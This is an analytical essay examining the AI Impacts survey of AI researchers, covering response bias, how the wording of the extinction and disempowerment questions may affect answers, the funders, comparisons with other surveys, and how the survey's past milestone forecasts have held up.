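AI Impacts thinks the linked pages revealed little about extinction. The abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about dates, and the 2022 results page doesn't mention extinction until well down the page. That may be true for someone who had never heard of the survey, but a researcher who had read about it in the *New York Times* wouldn't need a link to know what it was about. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are more likely to recognize the survey as it gets more publicity and as more of them have taken it before.

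In 2022, Grace sent the survey invitation under different logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, no logo, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before the later reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with its Future of Humanity Institute.

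Grace says the trial "was not a careful scientific experiment". She was trying to get more replies, so she sent small batches, changed other parts of the email at the same time and concentrated on whatever seemed promising. The trial is reasonable evidence that no logo greatly changed the number of replies, but much weaker evidence about who replied. A MIRI logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers given under each logo would test for this, but AI Impacts reports only the response rates.

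The 2016 wave is better evidence because AI Impacts was almost unknown then, so few people can have recognised it. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, the same as in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts also expects researchers who studied in the United States to be more likely to recognise the survey than those who studied in Asia. If recognition were raising the estimates, the US group should give higher ones. But in 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct extinction questions, while those who had studied in North America gave 5%.

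For 2024, AI Impacts added a link that people could use to say why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected the research to have, such as advocacy for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of more immediate ones. Grace says this tiny poll suggests that such objections might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. Two out of 12 is 17%, and with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly half.

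If 17% of non-respondents were objectors, all of them unconcerned, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share giving at least 10% would be modestly lower, at 34% instead of 40%. If 50% were objectors, it would be 23%. AI Impacts points out that the reasons people give may also be incomplete. Someone who says she has no time might have found 15 minutes if the subject had worried her more.

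### Payment and reminders

Paying people should reduce this kind of bias, because someone who answers for the money doesn't need a strong opinion about AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested payment on two randomly chosen groups of about 1,000 addresses each, offering one group $50 and the other nothing. The group offered money had a substantially higher response rate, so they extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They don't give the response rate for either group.

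Lilly suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers instead and offering each $100, since a smaller sample with a higher response rate could be more trustworthy than a large one with a low rate. Even if the response rate doubled to 30%, this would cost only $120,000. Someone, apparently Grace, replied on the forum that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but nobody answered in the thread.

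Reminders seem to have raised response rates at least as much as money did. The 2022 response rate rose from 8% or 9% to about 17% after several reminders. In 2023, most researchers received four reminders in the eight days after the invitation.

The reminders also allow an easy test for bias that AI Impacts doesn't report having tried. People who answered only after a fourth reminder almost didn't answer at all, so they may be more like the people who never answered than first-day respondents are. If concern about extinction fell steadily from the first day's replies to the last day's, the majority who never answered would probably be less concerned still. If concern stayed level, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the people who ignored all four reminders might differ from both early and late respondents.

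The payment test could serve the same purpose. If payment attracts people who are less interested in the subject, the paid group's answers should differ from those the unpaid group gave before it was offered payment too. But the unpaid group probably gave fewer than 100 replies before that offer, so the comparison could reveal only a large difference.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

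For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. They compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

The largest difference was in employment, with people in industry 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. AI Impacts puts women's response rate at 66% of the average. Grace and colleagues describe the same 66%, like the industry figure, as a comparison with non-respondents, which would put women's response rate nearer 70% of the average. Only about one in ten people in these samples were women, so the figure is imprecise either way, with a margin of error that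 runs from well under half to roughly equal.

These differences can't have distorted the results much by themselves. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But even if women made up 10% of the people invited and only 6.6% of respondents, and none of them gave an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance, correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall share who did from 38% to about 37%.

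Researchers who studied in Asia gave 39% of the HLMI forecasts for which Grace and colleagues report a region, and their HLMI date was 11 years earlier than the others'. If their response rate was 84% of the average, they would have given about 46% of the forecasts had they responded at the average rate, and correcting for this would make the survey's HLMI date less than a year earlier. They also gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation makes the survey's results slightly less alarming than they should be. The shortage of industry researchers probably matters little here, because they gave the same median as academics.

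Mitchell was right that senior people reply less often, but this seems to have little effect on the results. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience makes more difference. The figure falls to 51% among people with at least ten years in their current area and 48% among those with at least twenty. If people with at least twenty years made up a tenth of respondents but a fifth of those invited, correcting for it would lower the overall 58% by about one percentage point. Her worry about the "wisdom" the survey captures is harder to check, because the survey gives senior researchers' answers the same weight as anyone else's.

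The comparison is much weaker evidence about the bias that lilly had in mind. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked had no statistically significant association with people's answers about HLMI. An imbalance in those characteristics would therefore probably not skew the results much, but a balance in them also does little to show that respondents and non-respondents hold similar views. For example, if two male academics in Europe with 500 citations each disagree completely about extinction and only the worried one replies, the comparison will not reveal the bias.

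Grace and colleagues describe this check only for 2023, though their paper also covers the 2022 survey. They don't mention one for 2016 either, but the regression in the paper on the 2016 survey shows that the team had collected the same kinds of information about at least some respondents. The 2023 result doesn't necessarily apply to 2022, when AI Impacts invited authors from fewer venues and over a quarter of those who started the survey didn't finish it.

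### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts relies most on a different test. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, then looked only at those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

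Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to have taken a survey to warn people about it, and is also less likely to have heard of AI Impacts. The test therefore makes it very hard to argue that committed campaigners are producing the 5% median.

A cruder calculation supports this conclusion. Researchers who work on AI safety would nearly all be among the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject. Even if everyone in that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them all would lower the share of respondents who did so from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. AI Impacts says that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. It concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but there are too few of them to account for the result.

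But this rules out only the bias that comes from too many worried people answering. Lilly's objection was mostly that unconcerned people don't answer, and they may also have thought very little about the subject. For example, a researcher who has heard of AI extinction twice and dismissed it both times would belong in the low-thought group if she took the survey. If people like her delete the invitation, the low-thought respondents are a biased sample of low-thought researchers, and their 5% median doesn't show what the missing ones believe.

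The median can also miss differences between groups, because many people choose round numbers. For example, two groups can both have a median of 5% even if 51% of one group and 65% of the other gave 5% or more.

A table in Grace and colleagues' appendix seems to show a far stronger link between thought and concern, but its figure for people who had thought a lot about the subject can't be right. The table lists 71% of them as giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. Given the group sizes in the table, these percentages amount to about 1,000 people. Only about 1,030 respondents in the whole survey gave 10% *or more*, which would leave almost none among the many who had thought a moderate amount. The table is therefore not good evidence that interest in the subject distorts the results.

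### Typical rates and the fall to 10%

AI Impacts says the survey's 15% response rate was not low. It cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%. Surveys sent to more people had lower rates, and Hamilton's figures suggest around 10% for those sent to more than 20,000. By that standard, 15% is good. Grace and colleagues add that low response rates are common among scientists, and AI Impacts points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that had a rate of 4%.

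Lilly drew the opposite lesson from the same analysis, since 26% is much higher than 15% and few other large surveys are likely to have paid respondents as much. The comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion, because Hamilton wrote guidance for industry twenty years before the 2023 wave, and AI Impacts admits that it's hard to find clear evidence of what is typical. In any case, a typical response rate would show only that AI Impacts ran the survey competently. If unconcerned people avoid surveys about AI, they will avoid other teams' surveys too, and all of these surveys could be biased in the same way.

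Portfolio reports a 2024 response rate of 10%, about what Hamilton's analysis would predict for nearly 20,000 invitations. This continues the decline from 21% in 2016, although the mistaken invitations make the latest figure less certain. If 40% of respondents held a view and nobody else on the list did, the true share would be 4% at this response rate, compared with 6% at a 15% rate. The difference matters little because a 15% rate already allowed the true share to be almost anything.

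The decline in the response rate matters more for comparisons over time. The commenter who argued with lilly said that non-response does less harm when the survey is used to follow changes in opinion, since a constant bias affects every wave alike. This is right as long as *k* stays the same. Suppose 30% of researchers are concerned in both years, but *k* rises from 1.5 to 2 as the survey becomes better known and fewer people reply. The share among respondents would then rise from 39% to 46% without anyone changing their mind. Similarly, the forecast dates for HLMI could move earlier if people who expect it soon became more likely to reply. A fall in the response rate is a reason to repeat the 2023 comparison with non-respondents in every wave, though it doesn't show that *k* has changed.

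### Asking the people who did not reply

AI Impacts accepts in its *FAQ* that it could do more, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and estimating what difference that makes. This would be most informative if the larger payment were offered mainly to people who had already ignored the survey.

AI Impacts could pick 500 non-respondents at random and offer each $200 to answer a single question about extremely bad outcomes, by telephone if necessary. If 300 agreed, the payments would total $60,000, less than half the cost of paying everyone in 2023. The margin of error would be about six percentage points. If *k* is 2, about 22% of non-respondents should put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more, compared with 40% of respondents, so 300 answers would be enough to detect the difference.

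Some of the 500 would refuse again, and they might be the least concerned of all. But if 60% of the 500 answered, there would be much less uncertainty about the views of the majority who did not respond to the survey. AI Impacts currently has no answers from any of them.

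## Do the extinction questions push respondents towards alarming answers?

Critics say the wording of the questions inflated the probabilities that researchers gave for extinction, which could have happened even if every researcher on the list had replied. They argue that asking a researcher how likely AI is to end humanity invites her to treat that as a serious possibility, and that almost any answer above zero then makes news.

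### How the wording changed

The 2016 survey mentioned extinction only as an example of the worst of five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Researchers gave that outcome a median probability of 5%, which was immediately controversial. But the label also covers other outcomes, so readers can't tell from an answer whether the researcher had in mind extinction, a permanent dictatorship or mass poverty.

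In 2022, AI Impacts added two direct questions alongside this five-outcome question to clarify what respondents meant. The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome. In 2023, AI Impacts added the list of eleven worrying scenarios and a 100-year question, which is the general question with a time limit.

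The table shows the median answers. For 2024, Portfolio reports a median for the general question only.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 5% | 5% | 5% | – | 38% |
| General | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% | 47% |
| Control | not asked | 10% | 10% | – | 51% |
| 100-year | not asked | not asked | 5% | – | 41% |

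The control question's median is twice the general question's. If both groups reasoned consistently, the general question would get the higher answer, because any loss of control over AI that ends in extinction is also a case of AI advances causing extinction. AI Impacts offered two explanations in 2022. One was noise, since different people answered each question. The other was the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because the detail makes it easier to picture.

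The last column suggests that the answers differ less than the medians imply. In 2023 the shares giving at least 10% were 51% and 47%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. Because answers cluster at round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes half. The time limit seems to have had a real effect. It lowered that share by six percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce. A drop is also what we should expect, since an outcome can't be more likely within a set period than at any time.

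The rise in 2024 needs the same caution. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%. Across the three direct questions, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. That is probably more than sampling noise, though the lower response rate could account for some of it. The rise certainly doesn't mean that the typical researcher became twice as worried in fourteen months. The spread of the 2024 answers is also much wider than the change between waves. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%.

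### The claim that only 3% answered

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, has objected that only 3% of the researchers contacted in 2022 answered the extinction question, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for the figure.

Her arithmetic is roughly right. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, and Grace and colleagues report 149 answers to the general question and 162 to the control question, or 3.5% and 3.8%. But the answers went missing for several different reasons:

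| Stage in 2022 | People | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 4,271 | 100% |
| Answered something | 738 | 17% |
| Answered the five-outcome question | 559 | 13% |
| Answered either direct question | 311 | 7% |
| Answered the control question | 162 | 4% |

Most of the missing people never took part, and some left early, and both could have biased the results. But AI Impacts also gave the direct questions to only a subset of respondents, and divided that subset between two wordings. If the software does this at random, it adds noise but no bias. Many of the missing people therefore never saw the extinction question, so describing them all as researchers who didn't answer it wrongly suggests that they refused.

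With 162 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 69th-lowest answer to about the 94th-lowest. If the 2022 answers had much the same spread as those of 2023, that would be from around 5% to around 10%. So 162 answers are enough to rule out a median of 0.1% or 40% for people like the respondents, but not enough to tell 5% from 10%.

If researchers in 2022 had held exactly the views that AI Impacts measured a year later, a random 149 of them would have produced a median of 10% on the general question about one time in four, and a random 162 would have produced a median below 10% on the control question about two times in five. The 5% and 10% that AI Impacts reported in 2022 could easily have been reversed. Anyone who quoted only the 10% was relying on a figure that might have been 5% with a different random split.

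In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts answers this kind of objection with figures from 2023, when 2,637 people answered one of the three direct questions. That was 95% of everyone who took part, so the objection doesn't apply to the 2023 results. The 2023 figures don't answer the objection to the 2022 results, for which the five-outcome question provides a better defence. Of the 559 people who answered it, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The press claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction was therefore supported by more than 162 answers, as long as "extinction" also covered other extremely bad outcomes.

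AI Impacts also argues that the three direct questions can support one another. To be consistent, someone who gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance within a century must give it at least 5% for all time, so the median for the general risk among all respondents should be at least 5%. The logic is correct, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what people would have answered, because respondents gave answers to the control question that were at least as high as those to the general question, which includes it.

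### Asking about extinction directly

The 2023 results allow a rough test of whether the direct wording raises the numbers, because nearly everyone answered both the five-outcome question and one of the direct ones. The median was 5% for both the five-outcome question and the general question. But the mean rose from 9% on the five-outcome question to 16.2% on the general one, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from 38% to 47%. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the two types of question as close, which is true of the medians but not of the means.

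One might expect the five-outcome question to produce the higher probabilities. Respondents to that question were to assume that HLMI will exist, while those answering the general question should allow for the possibility that it never will. "Extremely bad" also seems to cover at least extinction and comparable outcomes.

The number of boxes may be part of the explanation. A researcher who has no idea of the answer might start from about 20% for each outcome and then adjust when dividing 100% among five outcomes, but start from 50% when asked about a single event that either happens or doesn't. Some people type "50%" to mean that they don't know. A few such answers would raise the mean a good deal without changing the median.

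Another possible reason is that some researchers don't think disempowerment would be extremely bad. A researcher might expect people to permanently hand control of the world to machines, to everyone's benefit. They could call that outcome "on balance good" in the five-outcome question and still count it as disempowerment later. The published data include each person's answers to both questions, so someone could check whether the increase comes mainly from answers of 50% or from a general upward shift.

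The direct wording appears to produce higher numbers, mostly among respondents who were already above the median. But it can't be responsible for the 5% median, which came from the five-outcome question in 2016, six years before AI Impacts asked anyone about extinction directly.

The wording doesn't dictate the answer either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the general question. Their mean answer beforehand was 50.5%, and the median fell in the range from 40% to 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the 2023 wave, so the comparison is weak evidence about who is right. But the median answer to nearly the same question was 5% among AI researchers and about 50% in this audience,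 and much of that difference must have come from the respondents.

### Assuming HLMI, and leaving out the mechanism

Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in 2023 because of the questions' "AI-doomer" perspective. He objects in particular that some of them require respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

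The assumption that HLMI will exist matters for anyone quoting the five-outcome results. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. She will answer 10%, as instructed, although she thinks the chance of reaching that outcome through HLMI is 4%. A newspaper that reports her answer as the chance of AI destroying humanity would more than double her actual estimate.

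But AI Impacts makes no such assumption in the three direct questions, and the answers to those are higher. Respondents may have carried the assumption over anyway, since they reach the direct questions near the end of a questionnaire that has already told them to imagine HLMI. AI Impacts could test this by putting the general question on the first page for some respondents.

Dietterich makes a stronger point when he says that even low answers can sound alarming. If the median were 1%, a journalist could still write that researchers see one chance in a hundred of human extinction. Only a median at or very near zero would be reassuring. Respondents can answer 0%, and in 2022 a quarter of them gave that probability to an extremely bad outcome.

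He also thinks the survey as a whole concentrates on how much people should worry. The list of eleven scenarios fits this description, because all of them are bad and AI Impacts offers no matching list of hopeful ones. Other parts of the questionnaire fit it less well. The five-outcome question has as many good options as bad ones, and in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Another question, which a survey designed only to produce alarm would probably have left out, asks how far people's concerns about AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 people who answered it that year, 55% chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

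AI Impacts has also tested a small change to its examples. Its question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research lists four examples of such research, including work on "long-term existential risks". In 2023, half the respondents who got this question saw a fifth example, about bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues found that adding it made no difference to the answers. This is some evidence against the idea that respondents follow whatever the examples suggest, though adding one present-day problem is a much smaller change than removing the existential risks.

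AI Impacts already has the data for a stricter test. About half of the 2023 respondents read Stuart Russell's argument about machines with badly specified goals, which compares the danger to the story of King Midas. If reading it makes people more pessimistic, those respondents should have given higher probabilities on the direct extinction questions than the other respondents did. Each group has well over a thousand people, which is enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points in the share giving a probability of at least 10%.

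Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that the questions invite "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how this would happen, what the hypothetical AI can do, or when it will be able to do it. He thinks such vague ideas distract from urgent existing problems.

The control question names a mechanism, though a broad one, and its median was higher than the general question's. More detail could make extinction sound more likely, as AI Impacts' suggestion about the representativeness heuristic implies. The general question is vague partly because it has to cover every route to extinction, including those nobody has thought of. To answer it properly, a researcher would have to list the routes she knows of, estimate the probability of each, and add something for the rest. Few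 people will do that in a 15-minute survey, and van Erven's description of the result as speculation is hard to dispute.

Specific questions can get alarming answers too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of people who work on AI risk, 272 experts rated 24 named risks in late 2025. The study's examples of catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But these experts had chosen to work on AI risk, and $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause, is far short of extinction. The study therefore can't show how ICML authors would answer an extinction question that specified a mechanism.

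Grace replied to these objections in Scientific American mainly by explaining the survey's purpose. She thinks it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them, though not to the exclusion of everything else. On attention to other problems, she said that "the different concerns all add together as an emphasis to be careful". In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts adds that half the 2023 respondents rated the eleven scenarios before extinction came up. This is a fair answer to the view that the survey is entirely about doom, but it doesn't address van Erven's point that respondents have to guess what they are estimating.

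### The funders

Some researchers suspect that the extinction questions reflect the views of AI Impacts' funders. The organization has received money from Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. On the 2022 results page, AI Impacts also thanks the FTX Future Fund for encouraging the project, which the fund planned to support financially until FTX went bankrupt. Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting effective altruists set the agenda for AI.

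Grace replied that the criticism "we are EAs" was "probably hard to head off". She pointed out that she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also said she doesn't know what all her colleagues believe about the risk, and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think.

AI Impacts gives a different answer in the *FAQ*. It says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money it raised specifically for the survey goes to respondents. AI Impacts says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then reintroduce bias out of obligation to the funder.

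That last argument misses part of the criticism. Paying respondents reduces bias in who answers, but the critics suspect bias in what AI Impacts asks, which even a perfect sample wouldn't remove. Their suspicion also doesn't depend on anyone wanting to please a funder. People who consider extinction the most important question about AI will naturally ask about it, and organisations that agree will pay for the survey. This seems to be roughly what happened, and it explains why the questions exist, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

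Readers can assess the questions without judging anyone's motives, because AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymised answers, and others have asked similar questions. Besides the 2% median that Zhang and colleagues got in 2019, Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is a low bar, and 64% disagreed. AI Impacts' results look fairly high compared with these, but a large minority of researchers takes the possibility seriously even when the question is worded quite differently.

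### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most troubling evidence about wording comes from a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues. One prompt gave people examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, answers to this prompt were almost a million times lower than answers to the other prompt. A millionfold drop would turn a median of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

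If AI researchers reacted in the same way, "5%" would mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". People asked for a percentage think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the smallest of these above zero is 1 in 100. People asked for "1 in X" can make the chance ten times smaller by typing another zero.

AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting that this is a big problem in its survey. A researcher who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels she must enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see why she would answer 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, such as 50%, which would be hard to interpret if 5% meant almost nothing. It would be odd if many respondents truly thought the chance was above 10% and many thought it was near zero, but hardly any thought it was around 5%. AI Impacts adds that, as far as it knows, the effect has appeared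 only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. It accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but that can't affect the median.

These are good arguments against rounding, in which a person has a tiny number in mind and enters the nearest convenient one. They are weaker if the person has no number in mind. Changing the question format moved researchers' forecasts of HLMI by 17 years, which suggests that many of them work out their numbers on the spot. Someone who starts with a feeling such as "probably not, but it worries me a bit" might turn it into 5% in one format and 1 in 10,000 in another. Respondents can also enter 50% to mean that they have no idea.

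AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If careful thought led people to tiny numbers, their probabilities should have been lower. But people who find the risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it than people who consider it negligible, so the comparison doesn't show how thinking about the risk changes a person's estimate.

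The "1 in X" answers aren't obviously more trustworthy either. Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the format at the same time, so we can't tell from the size of the fall which of them mattered. Being killed by lightning is very rare, and seeing it as an example could lower people's estimates, just as a box for percentages could raise them. A fairer set of examples would include some common risks.

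In a larger part of the same research, Karger and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% among AI experts (with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%), 2% among nuclear and biological risk experts, 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally, and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts' figure is compatible with AI Impacts' 5% for the next 100 years, especially since AI Impacts' question also covers disempowerment. Even the superforecasters' median is thousands of times higher than 1 in 20 million.

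AI Impacts could test how the question's format affects its own respondents' answers by giving 300 of them the general question in the form "1 in X" with no examples, and another 300 the same form with examples of both common and rare events. The 5% median from 2023 would fall if about one in seven of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance answered below 5% in another format.

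### What researchers worry about without prompting

Another way to avoid steering respondents towards extinction is to ask an open question that doesn't mention it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% gave answers that put existential risk first.

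The team sorted thousands of written answers into categories by hand, after trying automated methods. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, the main coder acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The coder also describes researchers' concerns as more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

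The question doesn't fully support that answer. The team asked only for each person's biggest worry, and a person can have several. A researcher might give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance at some point in the coming centuries, but name fraud as her biggest worry because she expects somebody to use a cloned voice to defraud her parents this year. She would fit both the 97% of O'Donovan's respondents who put something else first and the 51% of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Portfolio makes much the same point, and adds that the two surveys used different samples and methods.

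AI Impacts' own results have a similar ranking. In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. If AI Impacts had asked these people to name a single worry, far more of them would probably have chosen misinformation than extinction. The surveys would contradict each other only if O'Donovan and colleagues had asked for a probability and most people had answered close to zero.

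The 3% figure also depends on how answers were coded. If a respondent wrote that she worries most about a few companies gaining permanent control over everyone else, a coder could reasonably file that under concentration of power. But it would also fall under AI Impacts' general question if the disempowerment were severe enough. So 3% may understate how many researchers put *any* outcome covered by that question first.

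AI Impacts considers its own method stronger in most respects, though it is not a neutral judge. Besides the 4% response rate, it says that O'Donovan's team chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Even so, better sampling would be unlikely to turn 3% into a majority.

Answers to the open question do count against the common impression that AI researchers constantly worry about human extinction. Many give a probability of extinction or something comparable that most people would find shocking when AI Impacts asks for one, but very few bring the subject up when they can choose what to write about.

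### Extinction or disempowerment

The question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who reads "10%" in the results can't tell how much of it is for extinction. A researcher who gives extinction 10% and disempowerment nothing will enter the same answer as one who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9%. AI Impacts concedes this in the *FAQ*, where it lists uncertainty about which outcomes respondents have in mind among the survey's main weaknesses. It included disempowerment because it is interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity, not only in everyone dying, and the combined question is reasonable for that purpose.

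AI Impacts thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and in its experience AI researchers tend to express more concern about things other than extinction. Neither observation quantifies the share. AI Impacts also warns that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may make people think of different causes. Extinction might suggest an engineered virus, for example, while disempowerment might suggest companies and governments gradually handing their decisions to machines. Preventing these would require very different policies.

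Shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead, as AI Impacts accepts. Scientific American's own summary of the January 2024 headlines was that AI "could wipe out humanity". The five-outcome question doesn't isolate extinction either, because extinction is only its example of an extremely bad outcome. A one-line follow-up to the general question could do so by asking respondents how much of the probability they just gave is for a future with no people left.

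## Are the answers any use as forecasts?

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in 2023, also doubts that the answers have much value as predictions. He told Scientific American that most respondents probably don't analyze the risks carefully, and that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. He would rather see funding go to research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

He has a point about how the forecasts are produced. Researchers answer dozens of questions in about 15 minutes. AI Impacts asks some of them open-ended follow-up questions, but a forecast counts the same whether or not there is an argument behind it. Readers who see only a date can't tell how new developments should change it. If a researcher wrote that she expects HLMI in 2060 because robot hands are improving slowly, readers would know to bring her date forward after a breakthrough in robot hands.

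### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

AI researchers have made bad long-range forecasts before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a capability close to the definition of HLMI.

In their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. They give two reasons why AI researchers might do better. Progress in areas such as computer hardware and solar energy has been fairly regular over the long run, so people who know the trends in AI may be able to extend them. The average of many people's guesses is also often much better than one person's guess.

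But averaging doesn't correct errors that most of the field shares. In their paper on the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and that the answers vary too widely for most of them to be close to the truth.

Trained forecasters aren't an obvious replacement. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Scott Alexander (2023), in the *Asterisk* magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly*, examines the record of Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, mostly within months or a year. Its forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by a score of 1.25 across 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have known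 less about AI than other subjects.

### Six milestones

Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the weaknesses of AI forecasting. The ESPAI is an exception, because some of its forecasts are now old enough to check. The 2016 dates in the table come from Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts, counted from mid-2016. The 2022 dates are medians that Alexander took from the data, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

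| Milestone | Forecast made in 2016 | Forecast made in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | On time: 2019 |
| Beat the best human players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | 2024 | Late: not met by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2022 | 2027 | Late: not met by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 2022 | 2025 | Disputed |
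| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | Early: 2022 or 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2027 | Early: 2025 |

The poker forecast was very good. A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at Texas hold 'em in 2019, and Alexander's three judges agreed that this met the milestone.

The Putnam forecast from 2016 was about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for nearly a year by then, and the model had far more computing time than exam conditions would suggest, so a strict judge might want a result from a live contest. Even so, the researchers surveyed in 2022 came much closer than those surveyed in 2016.

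When AI reached the essay milestone depends on who marks the essays. One teacher gave two of ChatGPT's history essays below-average marks, which would rule out the first version of ChatGPT, but some people who had rejected that version accepted the version of Microsoft's Bing released a few months later. By either standard, the milestone arrived about three years before the published forecast.

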